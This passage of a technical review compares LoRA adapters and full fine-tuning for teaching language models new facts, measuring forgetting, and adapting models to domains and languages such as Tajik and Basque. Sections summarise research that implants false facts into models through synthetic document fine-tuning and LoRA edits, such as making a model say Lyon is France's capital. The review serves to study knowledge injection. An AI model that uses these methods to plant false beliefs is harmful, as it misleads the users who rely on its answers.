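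Results are more mixed for very small models. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (Yue, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a single LoRA adapter trained on 27,613 Wikipedia passages with retrieval from those passages, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, retrieval got 17.0% of answers exactly right and the adapter got 7.7%. But the adapter did better on two other tests, including StrategyQA, where it scored 55.3% and retrieval scored 43.3%. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so retrieval did worse than random guessing. The long passages in the prompt probably confused the small model about how to answer. Wikipedia is also a poor test of adding new knowledge, because most models are pretrained on it.

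Putting facts in the weights makes most sense for a small, stable set of information that nearly every request needs. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) taught models with about 4 billion active weights a fixed catalogue of software tools for industrial maintenance, which had taken up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in each prompt. With the best adapter, a model scored 0.65 for accuracy in choosing tools without seeing the catalogue, while the original model scored 0.47 with the catalogue in its prompt. But only the model with the adapter had been trained to write plans that use these tools, and there were only 30 test cases. The study therefore shows that an adapter can replace the catalogue in the prompt, but it doesn't show that storing the catalogue in the weights works better.

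### Many adapters instead of one

If each document had its own adapter, developers could add, replace or delete documents without retraining the rest. But choosing the right adapter for a question is hard. When Back and colleagues chose by text similarity, as retrieval systems usually do, the results could be worse than with a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. Merging the three most likely adapters only brought performance back to about the single adapter's level.

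Merging itself lowers scores. Even when Back and colleagues merged only adapters that the questions needed, scores fell with each one they added, from one up to five. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues saw a much steeper fall on FinQA, where the model scored 34.5 with the adapter for the top search result but 4.9 with the average of the adapters for the top three. They tried three more complicated ways of merging on four of the document collections, and every score was within about a point of the score from simple averaging.

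Part of the reason is that in an average of three adapters, the one with the answer acts at a third of its trained strength, and the other two push the model towards facts about other companies. Stored caches don't have to share the same weights, so the model can place several side by side and attend to the one it needs. With suitably trained Cartridges, its LongHealth score rose from 70.8 with one retrieved passage to 83.2 with ten.

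Training a single adapter on all 380 FinQA reports avoided the merging problem but scored only 13.0. The reports contain 392,000 tokens, far below what a rank-64 adapter could hold at 2 bits per weight. This is another case in which an adapter performed poorly well below its estimated capacity, though it doesn't prove that full training would fail too.

### Reciting a fact and using it

A model that can state a new fact may still fail to reason with it. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in Gemini models, and it may explain some of the differences between document collections in Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues' study. On TechQA, where the answer is a passage in the support note, LoRA scored within half a point of putting the document in the prompt. On FinQA, where the model has to pick out figures and build a calculation from them, LoRA scored 17.8 points lower. FinQA questions also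 require exact numbers, which are hard to store, so LoRA's low score there could reflect poor recall as well as poor reasoning.

Stories add another difficulty, because answering a question about them may depend on events many chapters apart. In Back and colleagues' tests on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a single adapter trained on the whole text always did better than separate adapters trained on different chunks. An adapter trained on only one chunk can't learn how that chunk's events relate to those in another.

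In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the strictest test of whether a model uses a new fact as it uses its other knowledge. They implanted false facts so that knowledge from pretraining could not be mistaken for successful learning. They counted a fact as deeply held if it affected the model's reasoning on related questions, survived challenges and the model's own re-examination, and resembled genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. In one test, the model had to make rough numerical estimates that depended on the implanted fact only through several steps.

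Synthetic document fine-tuning often met this standard, but stating the false fact in the prompt did not, and neither did methods that directly edit the few weights thought to store a fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes a large, varied collection of articles, reports and other texts that all take the false fact for granted, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them with LoRA. A low-rank update is therefore enough for a model to treat some new facts much as it treats those it learned in pretraining.

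The method worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The model's belief in them was brittle, and its internal activity differed from that for genuine knowledge. This is probably good news for anyone who wants models to resist obvious falsehoods. It also suggests that the difficulty of adding a fact depends on how much else the model would have to revise to accept it, which the number of bits in the fact doesn't measure.

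### What new facts do to the old ones

Teaching a model new facts can make its other answers less reliable. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked PaLM 2-M, a Google model, each question many times to find out which ones it could already answer correctly. They then fine-tuned it, apparently updating all its parameters, on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

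The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get questions wrong that it could previously answer, in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. A plausible explanation is that training on unfamiliar answers teaches the model to produce confident statements that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Stopping early avoided most of the damage because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts, so it is little help to someone who wants to add them.

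Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) found similar problems with LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, even though LoRA keeps most of the weights frozen. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on varying numbers of new facts. Mixing in facts the model could already answer correctly gave the best results, but scores on other question-answering tests still fell. The model also declined fewer questions, and when a few entities dominated the training data, it tended to give them as answers to other questions.

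Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* that the damage is uneven. They linked 432,562 facts from Wikidata into a network in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They then used LoRA to replace true facts with false ones, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, training on 150 question-and-answer pairs for each false fact and 500 on other subjects. Finally, they tested each model on facts one to five links away that it had answered correctly before.

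All four models, which had 2 to 31 billion weights, were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if its answer was an entity that many other facts also point to. Replacing one of these popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Popular facts may be more vulnerable to errors because the model uses the same internal pathways for many of them. Replacing a popular fact changed the model's attention to neighbouring entities more than replacing a rare one did.

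It is less clear that the errors spread from fact to fact, as the title suggests. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the correct answers one link away from the false fact became wrong, but so did 74.6% of those five links away, where the connection is remote. In another, the researchers taught the same model 100 false facts from CounterFact, and it lost 89.9% of its correct answers to questions that shared no entity with those facts. They used 50 unrelated questions to check for general collapse, but losses this large look more like a model that has become bad at answering questions.

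The false facts may have caused the harm, since a model trained to give some wrong answers may learn to give them in general. Adding true facts might do much less harm. The scoring also required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to full-parameter training.

The paper's remedy was to add a training penalty whenever the model's predictions on a small set of true, popular facts moved away from the original model's. For Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the average share of lost answers across the five distances from 79.8% to 68.0%, while the same penalty with randomly chosen facts reduced it only to 74.7%. On a different set of false facts, MQuAKE-CF, the popular-fact penalty reduced losses from 89.7% to 41.4%. Gemma-4-31B lost only 9.3% of its answers on the same set without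 any penalty, so the harm from an update depends heavily on the model and the facts.

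## What each method forgets, and why

In the experiments on new facts, even models trained with LoRA lost many answers they had got right before. That fits badly with the common belief that a small update protects what a model already knew. The belief usually comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Frankle and colleagues, but the study's results are more mixed than its title suggests. Later work has found that the learning rate, the number of tasks trained in sequence and the source of the training data can matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full training.

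### The study behind the belief

Biderman and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming and mathematics. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages containing mathematics. For instruction training, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers or 103 million tokens of maths problems and solutions, repeated up to 16 times. They compared full training with LoRA adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every weight matrix, after searching thoroughly for a good learning rate for each method.

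Learning was measured by the score on HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics, and forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. Random guessing would average about 0.33 on those three. The table gives the best learning score for each method and the ability it retained, usually at or near the end of training. The LoRA figures are for rank 256 except where marked.

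| Training | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Retained, full | Retained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instructions | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Maths, instructions | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

The title describes the first row well. LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match what full training had learned from the first 4 billion, but it kept more of the model's general ability. In mathematics, full training learned far more from the web pages and forgot hardly any more than LoRA. This is probably because the pages are mostly ordinary English, so training on them also rehearsed what the model already knew. Biderman and colleagues saw less forgetting on this dataset than on any other.

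A model can forget less by learning less, so the useful comparison is how much each method forgets for the same gain. The results differed between datasets. On programming instructions, rank-256 LoRA matched full training's HumanEval score and forgot less. On maths instructions, full training had a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues wrote that these differences make it hard to conclude that the two methods offer fundamentally different trade-offs, a more cautious claim than their title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less".

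Two of their other experiments bear on alignment training. When they fine-tuned the model on Tulu 2, a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, LoRA matched full training in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at lower ranks. It also forgot less in longer runs of six passes over the data. In the other experiment, they tried to reduce forgetting in full training on programming instructions with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the computation. Neither helped much, so not every restraint on training would have protected the model on that dataset as LoRA did.

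### New directions in the weight matrices

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked in the weights for differences between the two methods. They studied the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had released and a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They also trained RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, on six tasks.

Their tool was singular value decomposition, which Dennis and colleagues had used to split an update into pieces of the form $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. Shuttleworth and colleagues applied it to the whole weight matrix, before and after fine-tuning. They took the output directions $u_i$ (the singular vectors) of the ten strongest pieces of each fine-tuned matrix and compared each one, $y_j$, with every such vector $x_i$ of the original matrix. They called $y_j$ an intruder dimension if

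$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so an intruder dimension is a strong direction that resembles none of the original ones. The paper tests a wide range of thresholds $\epsilon$.

A vector can resemble none of the original vectors, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of many of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all 4,096 original vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

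Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruder dimensions among their ten strongest vectors. They kept the original directions and changed each slightly. Llama 2 models trained with LoRA had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none. This makes sense if a low-rank adapter has to concentrate its whole effect in a few directions, which then become strong enough to be among the matrix's main directions.

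To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update and $i$ is the intruder. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. For a rank-256 Llama 2 model trained on maths problems, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. For RoBERTa on one task, a $\lambda$ of 0.7 also undid a third of the forgetting, without lowering accuracy. Strengthening the intruders made forgetting worse.

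This is good evidence that part of LoRA's update does harm and is hardly needed for the task, but weaker evidence that intruder dimensions are a special cause of forgetting. As a control, the researchers weakened original directions of similar strength, and forgetting rose. But damage is to be expected when those directions come from pretraining. Weakening an intruder mostly moves the weights back towards the original model, which tends to restore old abilities whatever the training method. A fairer control would shrink the rest of the LoRA update by the same amount.

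### When LoRA forgets more

Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed that LoRA generally forgets less than full fine-tuning, though they found exceptions. Their LoRA-trained RoBERTa models forgot less even though both methods reached equal accuracy on the new task, so the advantage did not come only from learning less.

A high learning rate was one factor in forgetting. On a RoBERTa task with rank-8 LoRA, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than the full fine-tuning baseline. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97 in these runs and 0.59 in the Llama 2 models. Accuracy on the new task had no significant relation to the number of intruder dimensions in either case, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the forgetting.

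The scaling constant $\alpha$ also affected forgetting. Models with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 did as well on the new task as models with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, but forgot much more. With $\alpha$ at 8, even high-rank adapters developed intruder dimensions, and their updates had a much lower effective rank. A developer can therefore train a rank-256 adapter and get an update that behaves like that of a much smaller adapter.

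The most practical exception is training on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, and after each one they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new adapter. At every rank, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full training did, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions to those already there. This matters for anyone who plans to update a model monthly by merging successive adapters. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping the adapters separate, which also lets a developer remove any of them later.

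### Comparing whole trade-off curves

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) concluded that full training can forget less than LoRA while learning at least as much, contrary to the common belief. They compared the methods using trade-off curves. For each method, they trained at several learning rates, saved the model at intervals, and plotted every saved version by how much it had learned and how much it had retained. They kept only the versions that no other version from the same method beat on both measures. These points form the curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the most the method retained at each level of learning.

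Researchers pretrained a GPT-2 model with 123 million weights on 8 billion tokens of web text, once with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and once with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit. They then fine-tuned both models. Full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when it used the same optimizer as pretraining. For every LoRA version, there was a model fully fine-tuned with the matching optimizer that forgot less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning with AdamW also had the best trade-off curve on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW.

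Liu and colleagues still found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full training when, like Biderman and colleagues, they chose for each method the learning rate at which it learned the most mathematics. At lower rates, full training learned more than LoRA and forgot less.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that at the learning rate with the highest gain, full training gains 30 points on the new task and loses 10 elsewhere, while LoRA gains 25 and loses 5, so LoRA learns less and forgets less. Now suppose that full training at a lower rate gains 26 and loses 4. It beats LoRA on both measures, but a comparison that used only the rate with the highest gain would miss this. Each curve that Biderman and colleagues drew followed one learning rate as training continued, and they did not explore full training at a lower rate.

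The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 only on MetaMathQA, and for GPT-2 they list LoRA settings only for that dataset. Biderman and colleagues had used the same maths problems and had already found a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting with full training. LoRA's clearest advantage was in programming, and Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a lower learning rate would remove it.

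For the effect of the optimizer, Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how an update acts on old inputs. After pretraining, the model is close to a minimum of its loss on pretraining text, so a small step in any direction barely changes that loss at first. What matters is how steeply the loss curves upward. With several approximations, they reduce the extra loss from changing one layer by $\Delta W$ to something proportional to

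$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. A change does no harm if old text never produces the inputs it acts on, however large the change is. A small change can do a lot of harm if it acts on inputs that old text produces all the time.

Pretraining with AdamW tends to leave these inputs sparse, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. AdamW also moves every weight by a similar amount $\eta$ in each step, so an output can change by at most $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries. For an input of a given length, that sum is small when the input is sparse. AdamW's updates therefore suit a model pretrained with AdamW. LoRA's update must be a product of two thin matrices, so it can't take the best form. The proof depends on strong simplifying assumptions, and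 Liu and colleagues name the small size of most of their models as a limitation.

### A much larger gap in an image model

LoRA had a far bigger advantage in a study of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with written descriptions. CLIP can sort images into categories it was never trained to recognise by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP on one kind of image at a time, using either full training of the image half of the model or rank-8 LoRA. Xia measured forgetting by how much of its original accuracy CLIP kept on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 categories. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the new task and the percentage of the original CIFAR-100 accuracy retained, both at the learning rate that did best on validation images.

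| New task | Full training: new / retained | LoRA: new / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 97.2 / 41.2 | 95.2 / 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | 88.3 / 21.8 | 89.9 / 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 / 21.4 | 71.2 / 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 94.6 / 7.0 | 80.8 / 67.2 |

LoRA learned much less on traffic signs, so that row is not a fair comparison. On the other three tasks, the two methods learned about equally well, and LoRA retained at least twice as much.

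Xia tried four learning rates, from 0.000003 to 0.0001, with three random seeds each. On the satellite images, full training retained 3.7% at the highest rate and 55.0% at the lowest, still far below LoRA's 86.4%. These results rule out the simplest objection, that full training only needed a somewhat lower rate.

But four learning rates don't show the whole trade-off between learning and retention. Both methods used the same four, although LoRA usually works best at a rate ten or more times higher than full training does. On all four tasks, LoRA did best in validation at the highest rate tested, so its best rate may be higher still. At a higher rate, LoRA might have learned more, particularly about traffic signs, but would probably have lost some of its lead in retention. Full training might have retained more at a rate below 0.000003 or after fewer steps.

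When Xia repeated the satellite-image experiment, averaging the fully trained weights equally with the original weights raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the new task was still 94.5%. That balance is about as good as LoRA's, which had 95.2% accuracy and 86.4% retention. Full training could therefore reach a good trade-off with averaging, but without it, none of the learning rates Xia used was enough. The results still show that a developer who chooses the learning rate only by accuracy on the new task will lose much more of the model's earlier ability with full training than with LoRA.

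It's also uncertain how far this applies to language models. CLIP's old skill depends on its image half staying matched to its text half. Xia kept the text half frozen, and nothing in the new training rewarded keeping the two matched. Some of the apparent loss of image knowledge may be a mismatch between the two halves.

### Training on the model's own answers

The training data can matter more than the method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, tested old abilities on six general benchmarks, and plotted new-task scores against old scores for each kind of training. Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task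 while its old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new scores only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp fall in the old scores.

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised training in two ways that could explain why it forgets less. The model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by testing one method that trained only on the model's own correct answers and another that trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first forgot as little as full reinforcement learning and the second forgot about as much as supervised training, so the reduced forgetting came from training on the model's own answers.

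For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Training on its own correct answers pushes it towards 80% A and 20% B, which keeps its original preference between them. Supervised training on answers from an outside author who always writes B pushes it towards 100% B. Both models would then always be right, but the second would be much further from the original, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats compared with 0.7 for the first. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples always gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are never wrong.

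They also found that this distance, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. They trained a toy network to tell odd digits from even ones and tested how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with between 34% and 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved and about half for changes in internal activity. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

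In the toy network, the researchers could also work out which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So supervised training does not have to cause more forgetting, as long as its examples stay close to what the model would have written.

The study compares kinds of training, not full training with LoRA, but its findings bear on that choice too. If the distance the weights move is a poor guide to forgetting, the number of trainable weights is unlikely to be a good one. The divergence also gives developers a practical check, because they can measure it during training without testing old abilities. The law is still only an observed pattern, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest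 models.

One of their side experiments helps explain the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. When they trained with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit bfloat16, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse. In their setting, at least, the "unchanged" weights had moved by amounts too small for the 16-bit format to record.

### Updating only the memory a fact needs

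Training on the model's own answers can't teach it a fact it has never seen, because it would almost never produce the right answer. For new facts, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, instead tried choosing which weights to change. Their approach resembles what the formula from Liu and colleagues implies, which is to change weights that the model rarely uses on old text.

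They used a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward layers. The memory is a table with a million slots, each holding a trainable vector. For each token, the model looks up only the few dozen slots per lookup head that best match its current internal state. Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused severe forgetting, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. So Lin and colleagues gave each slot $i$ a score:

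$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_B(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the current batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary web text, and $n_B(i)$ is how many of those use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot used in all of them scores $\log 1 = 0$, however much the new fact uses it. For a slot used in none of them, the score is its share of the current batch's slot use multiplied by about 6.9. Each training step changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

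The test was severe because the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact. Its score on Natural Questions, which it had not been training on, fell by 89% after full training, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory training. Sparse memory training also taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. LoRA caused less forgetting than full training here, but it still gave the model little protection.

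Lin and colleagues avoided some of the usual weaknesses in such comparisons. They varied the learning rate for full training and the rank, scaling and learning rate for LoRA, and sparse memory training still had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. They trained the sparse method with a different optimizer from the other two, but it also forgot less when all three used AdamW. In a second test, with varied synthetic text based on Wikipedia articles, full training and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method but again forgot more.

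However, the sparse method used a different base model, which started with better scores. Most existing models also have no memory layer. The follow-up *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models. It reports that, on two sets of factual questions, these models learned quickly and forgot very little, while fully trained models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

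The sparse method works by storing different facts in different slots, whereas every fact trained into a LoRA adapter has to share the same few directions. Its success doesn't mean that the total update has to be small, since at 500 slots per step, 1,000 steps could change up to half the table.

*PALoRA* (Bilgin, Barry et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary LoRA. The method first trains a model on a skill such as mathematics by adjusting only the strengths of each matrix's existing singular directions. The skill presumably depends on the directions whose strengths change most. The method then trains a LoRA adapter on new facts, with a penalty for changing the output along the 64 most important of those directions in each matrix. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, this preserved on average 95% of the skill-trained models' reasoning performance, and recall of the new facts remained competitive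 with other methods.

The important directions were scattered among the strong and the weak ones, so protecting only the strongest would have missed many of them, and several earlier methods do just that. But Bilgin and colleagues' method requires choosing in advance which skill to protect, and a general assistant has far more skills than anyone could list.

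## Moving a model to a new domain or language

A model being adapted to medicine or a new language needs new facts, new vocabulary, practice at new tasks and often a new style of answering, and it should keep its general skills. The common rule is to use full training for facts and a narrow method for style, so it gives no clear advice for a job that needs both. In practice, developers split the work into stages and often change the method or its settings between stages.

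*Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an assistant for schools in Tajikistan, built from Google's Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion weights. Gemma splits Tajik words into 2.38 tokens on average and English words into 1.78, one sign that it had seen much less Tajik than English. The models had to learn Tajik grammar and spelling, the country's history and institutions, how to answer exam questions, and how to explain things as a teacher would.

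### The order of the stages

Teams usually start with continued pretraining on raw text, then do instruction tuning on example dialogues. Many add a last step to repair skills the model lost in the process. Raw text comes first because there is far more of it and it contains most of the vocabulary and facts. But training on raw text teaches the model to continue documents, so it can undo earlier training in answering questions.

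*IKnow* (2025) reports an extreme example with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. Full-parameter training on raw text lowered the model's score on the question-answering test RepliQA from 34.7 to 0.2, while LoRA training on raw text raised it to 37.2. Neither method changed the score on a second test, SciQAG, by more than 0.4 points, so full-parameter training had probably stopped the model from answering RepliQA questions in a usable form, rather than erased its knowledge in general. Presenting the domain text as instructions and answers prevented the drop even with full-parameter training, with RepliQA scores of 35.5 to 36.8.

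Starting from a base model avoids the problem, but the developer must then do the alignment training too. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, points out that this can require private data and reward models that only large laboratories have. Developers with fewer resources can train a finished assistant on the new domain and repair it afterwards, or do the domain training separately and merge the result into the assistant.

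### Tajik in three stages

Liashkov and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma 3 on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik web pages, books, school textbooks and translated educational material. They used LoRA because they couldn't afford full training. The adapters had rank 128 on the smaller model and 64 on the larger one, and covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They also trained the whole embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector. This stage of training took less than two days on eight processors.

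For the second stage, they used 40,000 synthetic examples in the style of a teacher and cut the rank to 32. They reasoned that instruction tuning shapes behaviour and adds little knowledge, so it needs fewer trainable weights, and that a high rank would overfit such a small dataset. This applies the common rule within LoRA, using a high rank for knowledge and a low rank for behaviour.

However, they didn't test the rule, since they report no run with full training or a different rank. They also hardly followed it. The share of trainable weights in the smaller model fell only from 11.3% to 8.4%, because the embedding layer stayed trainable in both stages. Based on those two figures, embeddings made up about two thirds of the trained weights in the first stage and almost nine tenths in the second.

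The first stage is also a rare case in which an adapter may have been too small to memorise its data. The smaller model's rank-128 adapter had about half a billion weights. At two bits per weight it could hold about a billion bits, while 1.9 billion tokens contain roughly 1.9 billion bits at one bit per token. This doesn't show that capacity limited Soro, because the embeddings provided extra capacity and a model can learn a language without memorising the text.

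In the third stage, the team merged each model with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3. The table gives average accuracy on six Tajik multiple-choice tests with four options per question.

| Model size | Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 | Soro before merging | Soro after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights | 50.4% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| 27 billion weights | 55.8% | 62.3% | 63.8% |

The gain was largest in grammar and vocabulary, at more than 10 points. Liashkov and colleagues report that Tajik training did not substantially lower English scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and that merging closed most of the gap. But MMLU was their only English test. A model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions while getting worse at writing code or following complicated instructions. In a pilot that has grown to 100 schools, Soro sometimes gave wrong answers about very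 local subjects, such as regional geography.

### Adding weight differences

Merging combines models by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. Suppose $\theta_0$ is a base model, $\theta_D$ is the same model after continued pretraining on a new domain, and $\theta_I$ is the original developer's instruction-tuned version of $\theta_0$. One can then add the domain change to the instruction-tuned model:

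$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_I + \gamma(\theta_D - \theta_0)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much of the domain change to add. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 after domain training and 0.47 in the instruction-tuned model, then with $\gamma = 0.7$ the merged weight is $0.47 + 0.7 \times 0.04 = 0.498$.

This can work because both trained models started from the same weights. For small changes $a$ and $b$, the model's output is approximately

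$$f(\theta_0 + a + b) \approx f(\theta_0) + \nabla f \cdot a + \nabla f \cdot b$$

so the effects of the two changes simply add up. With larger changes the approximation fails, and the two sets of changes can interfere with each other.

Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, used the method to add Swahili, Urdu and Galician to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the base model on about 1.2 billion tokens of each language, then added 0.7 times the resulting weight change to Meta's instruction-tuned model. The resulting model could follow instructions in the new language, although they had used no instruction data in that language.

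Soro's merge was a weighted average, with 80% Soro and 20% Google's model. If $\Delta_S$ is the total change from Tajik training and $\Delta_G$ is the change from Google's post-training, the result is

$$\theta_0 + 0.8\,\Delta_S + 0.2\,\Delta_G$$

So the merge added a fifth of Google's post-training but also removed a fifth of the Tajik training. Some of the gain of 1.5 to 1.8 points may come from that removal, since a partial return to the original weights also helped the CLIP image model recover old skills. Averaging Soro with the Gemma 3 base model would show how much of the gain comes from the removal. Liashkov and colleagues chose the 80/20 ratio by its score on the same Tajik tests, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new questions.

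### LoRA and full training on new languages

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) compared the two methods by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same Basque text, about 4.7 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on Basque text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also used multiple-choice questions in Basque and puzzles with no natural language in them. In the puzzles, the model has to work out a rule, such as picking the largest of three numbers, from a few examples in its prompt.

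| Training | Basque perplexity | Basque questions | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.43% | 44.67% |
| Full, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89% | 20.12% |
| LoRA, Basque only | 3.68 | 28.03% | 39.61% |
| Full, with 20% English | 3.35 | 34.14% | 43.43% |

When trained on Basque text alone, the model kept most of its ability to learn from examples with LoRA but lost more than half of it with full training. Neither method made the model much better at answering questions in Basque. Elhady and colleagues suggest that LoRA kept the weights too close to their starting point for the model to learn the language well. But LoRA's perplexity was almost as low as full training's, and full training did hardly any better on the questions, so that can't be the whole explanation.

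Adding English helped far more than switching methods. Without English, the model's puzzle score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered, and its weights moved further in the first ten steps than in the entire run with English. Elhady and colleagues then used English in only the first tenth of training, and the model scored 35.12% on the Basque questions, slightly better than with English throughout. Adding English made much less difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which was already better at Basque. It scored 54.84% without English and 55.75% with it.

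In their study of Swahili, Urdu and Galician, Owodunni and Kumar also found that full training caused the most forgetting and a rank-8 LoRA caused less. Earlier research had suggested that models like Llama process the input language in their early layers, use something close to English in the middle, and translate back at the end. Owodunni and Kumar preserved the old languages best by leaving the middle layers unchanged. They put adapters on only the first ten layers and the last two, and also trained the embeddings and the output layer. The model learned about as much this way as with ordinary LoRA.

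LoRA doesn't always reduce forgetting. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found similar forgetting with LoRA and full training when the new task was translation. It suggests that LoRA had an advantage in Biderman and colleagues' work because code and mathematics are far from ordinary text, whereas the models in the translation study could already translate well. That explanation is plausible but untested. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a small comparison across tasks and languages, found an average difference of only 0.04 percentage points between the two methods, but in about a third of individual cases one method helped the model and the other harmed it.

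### Medical text and medical knowledge

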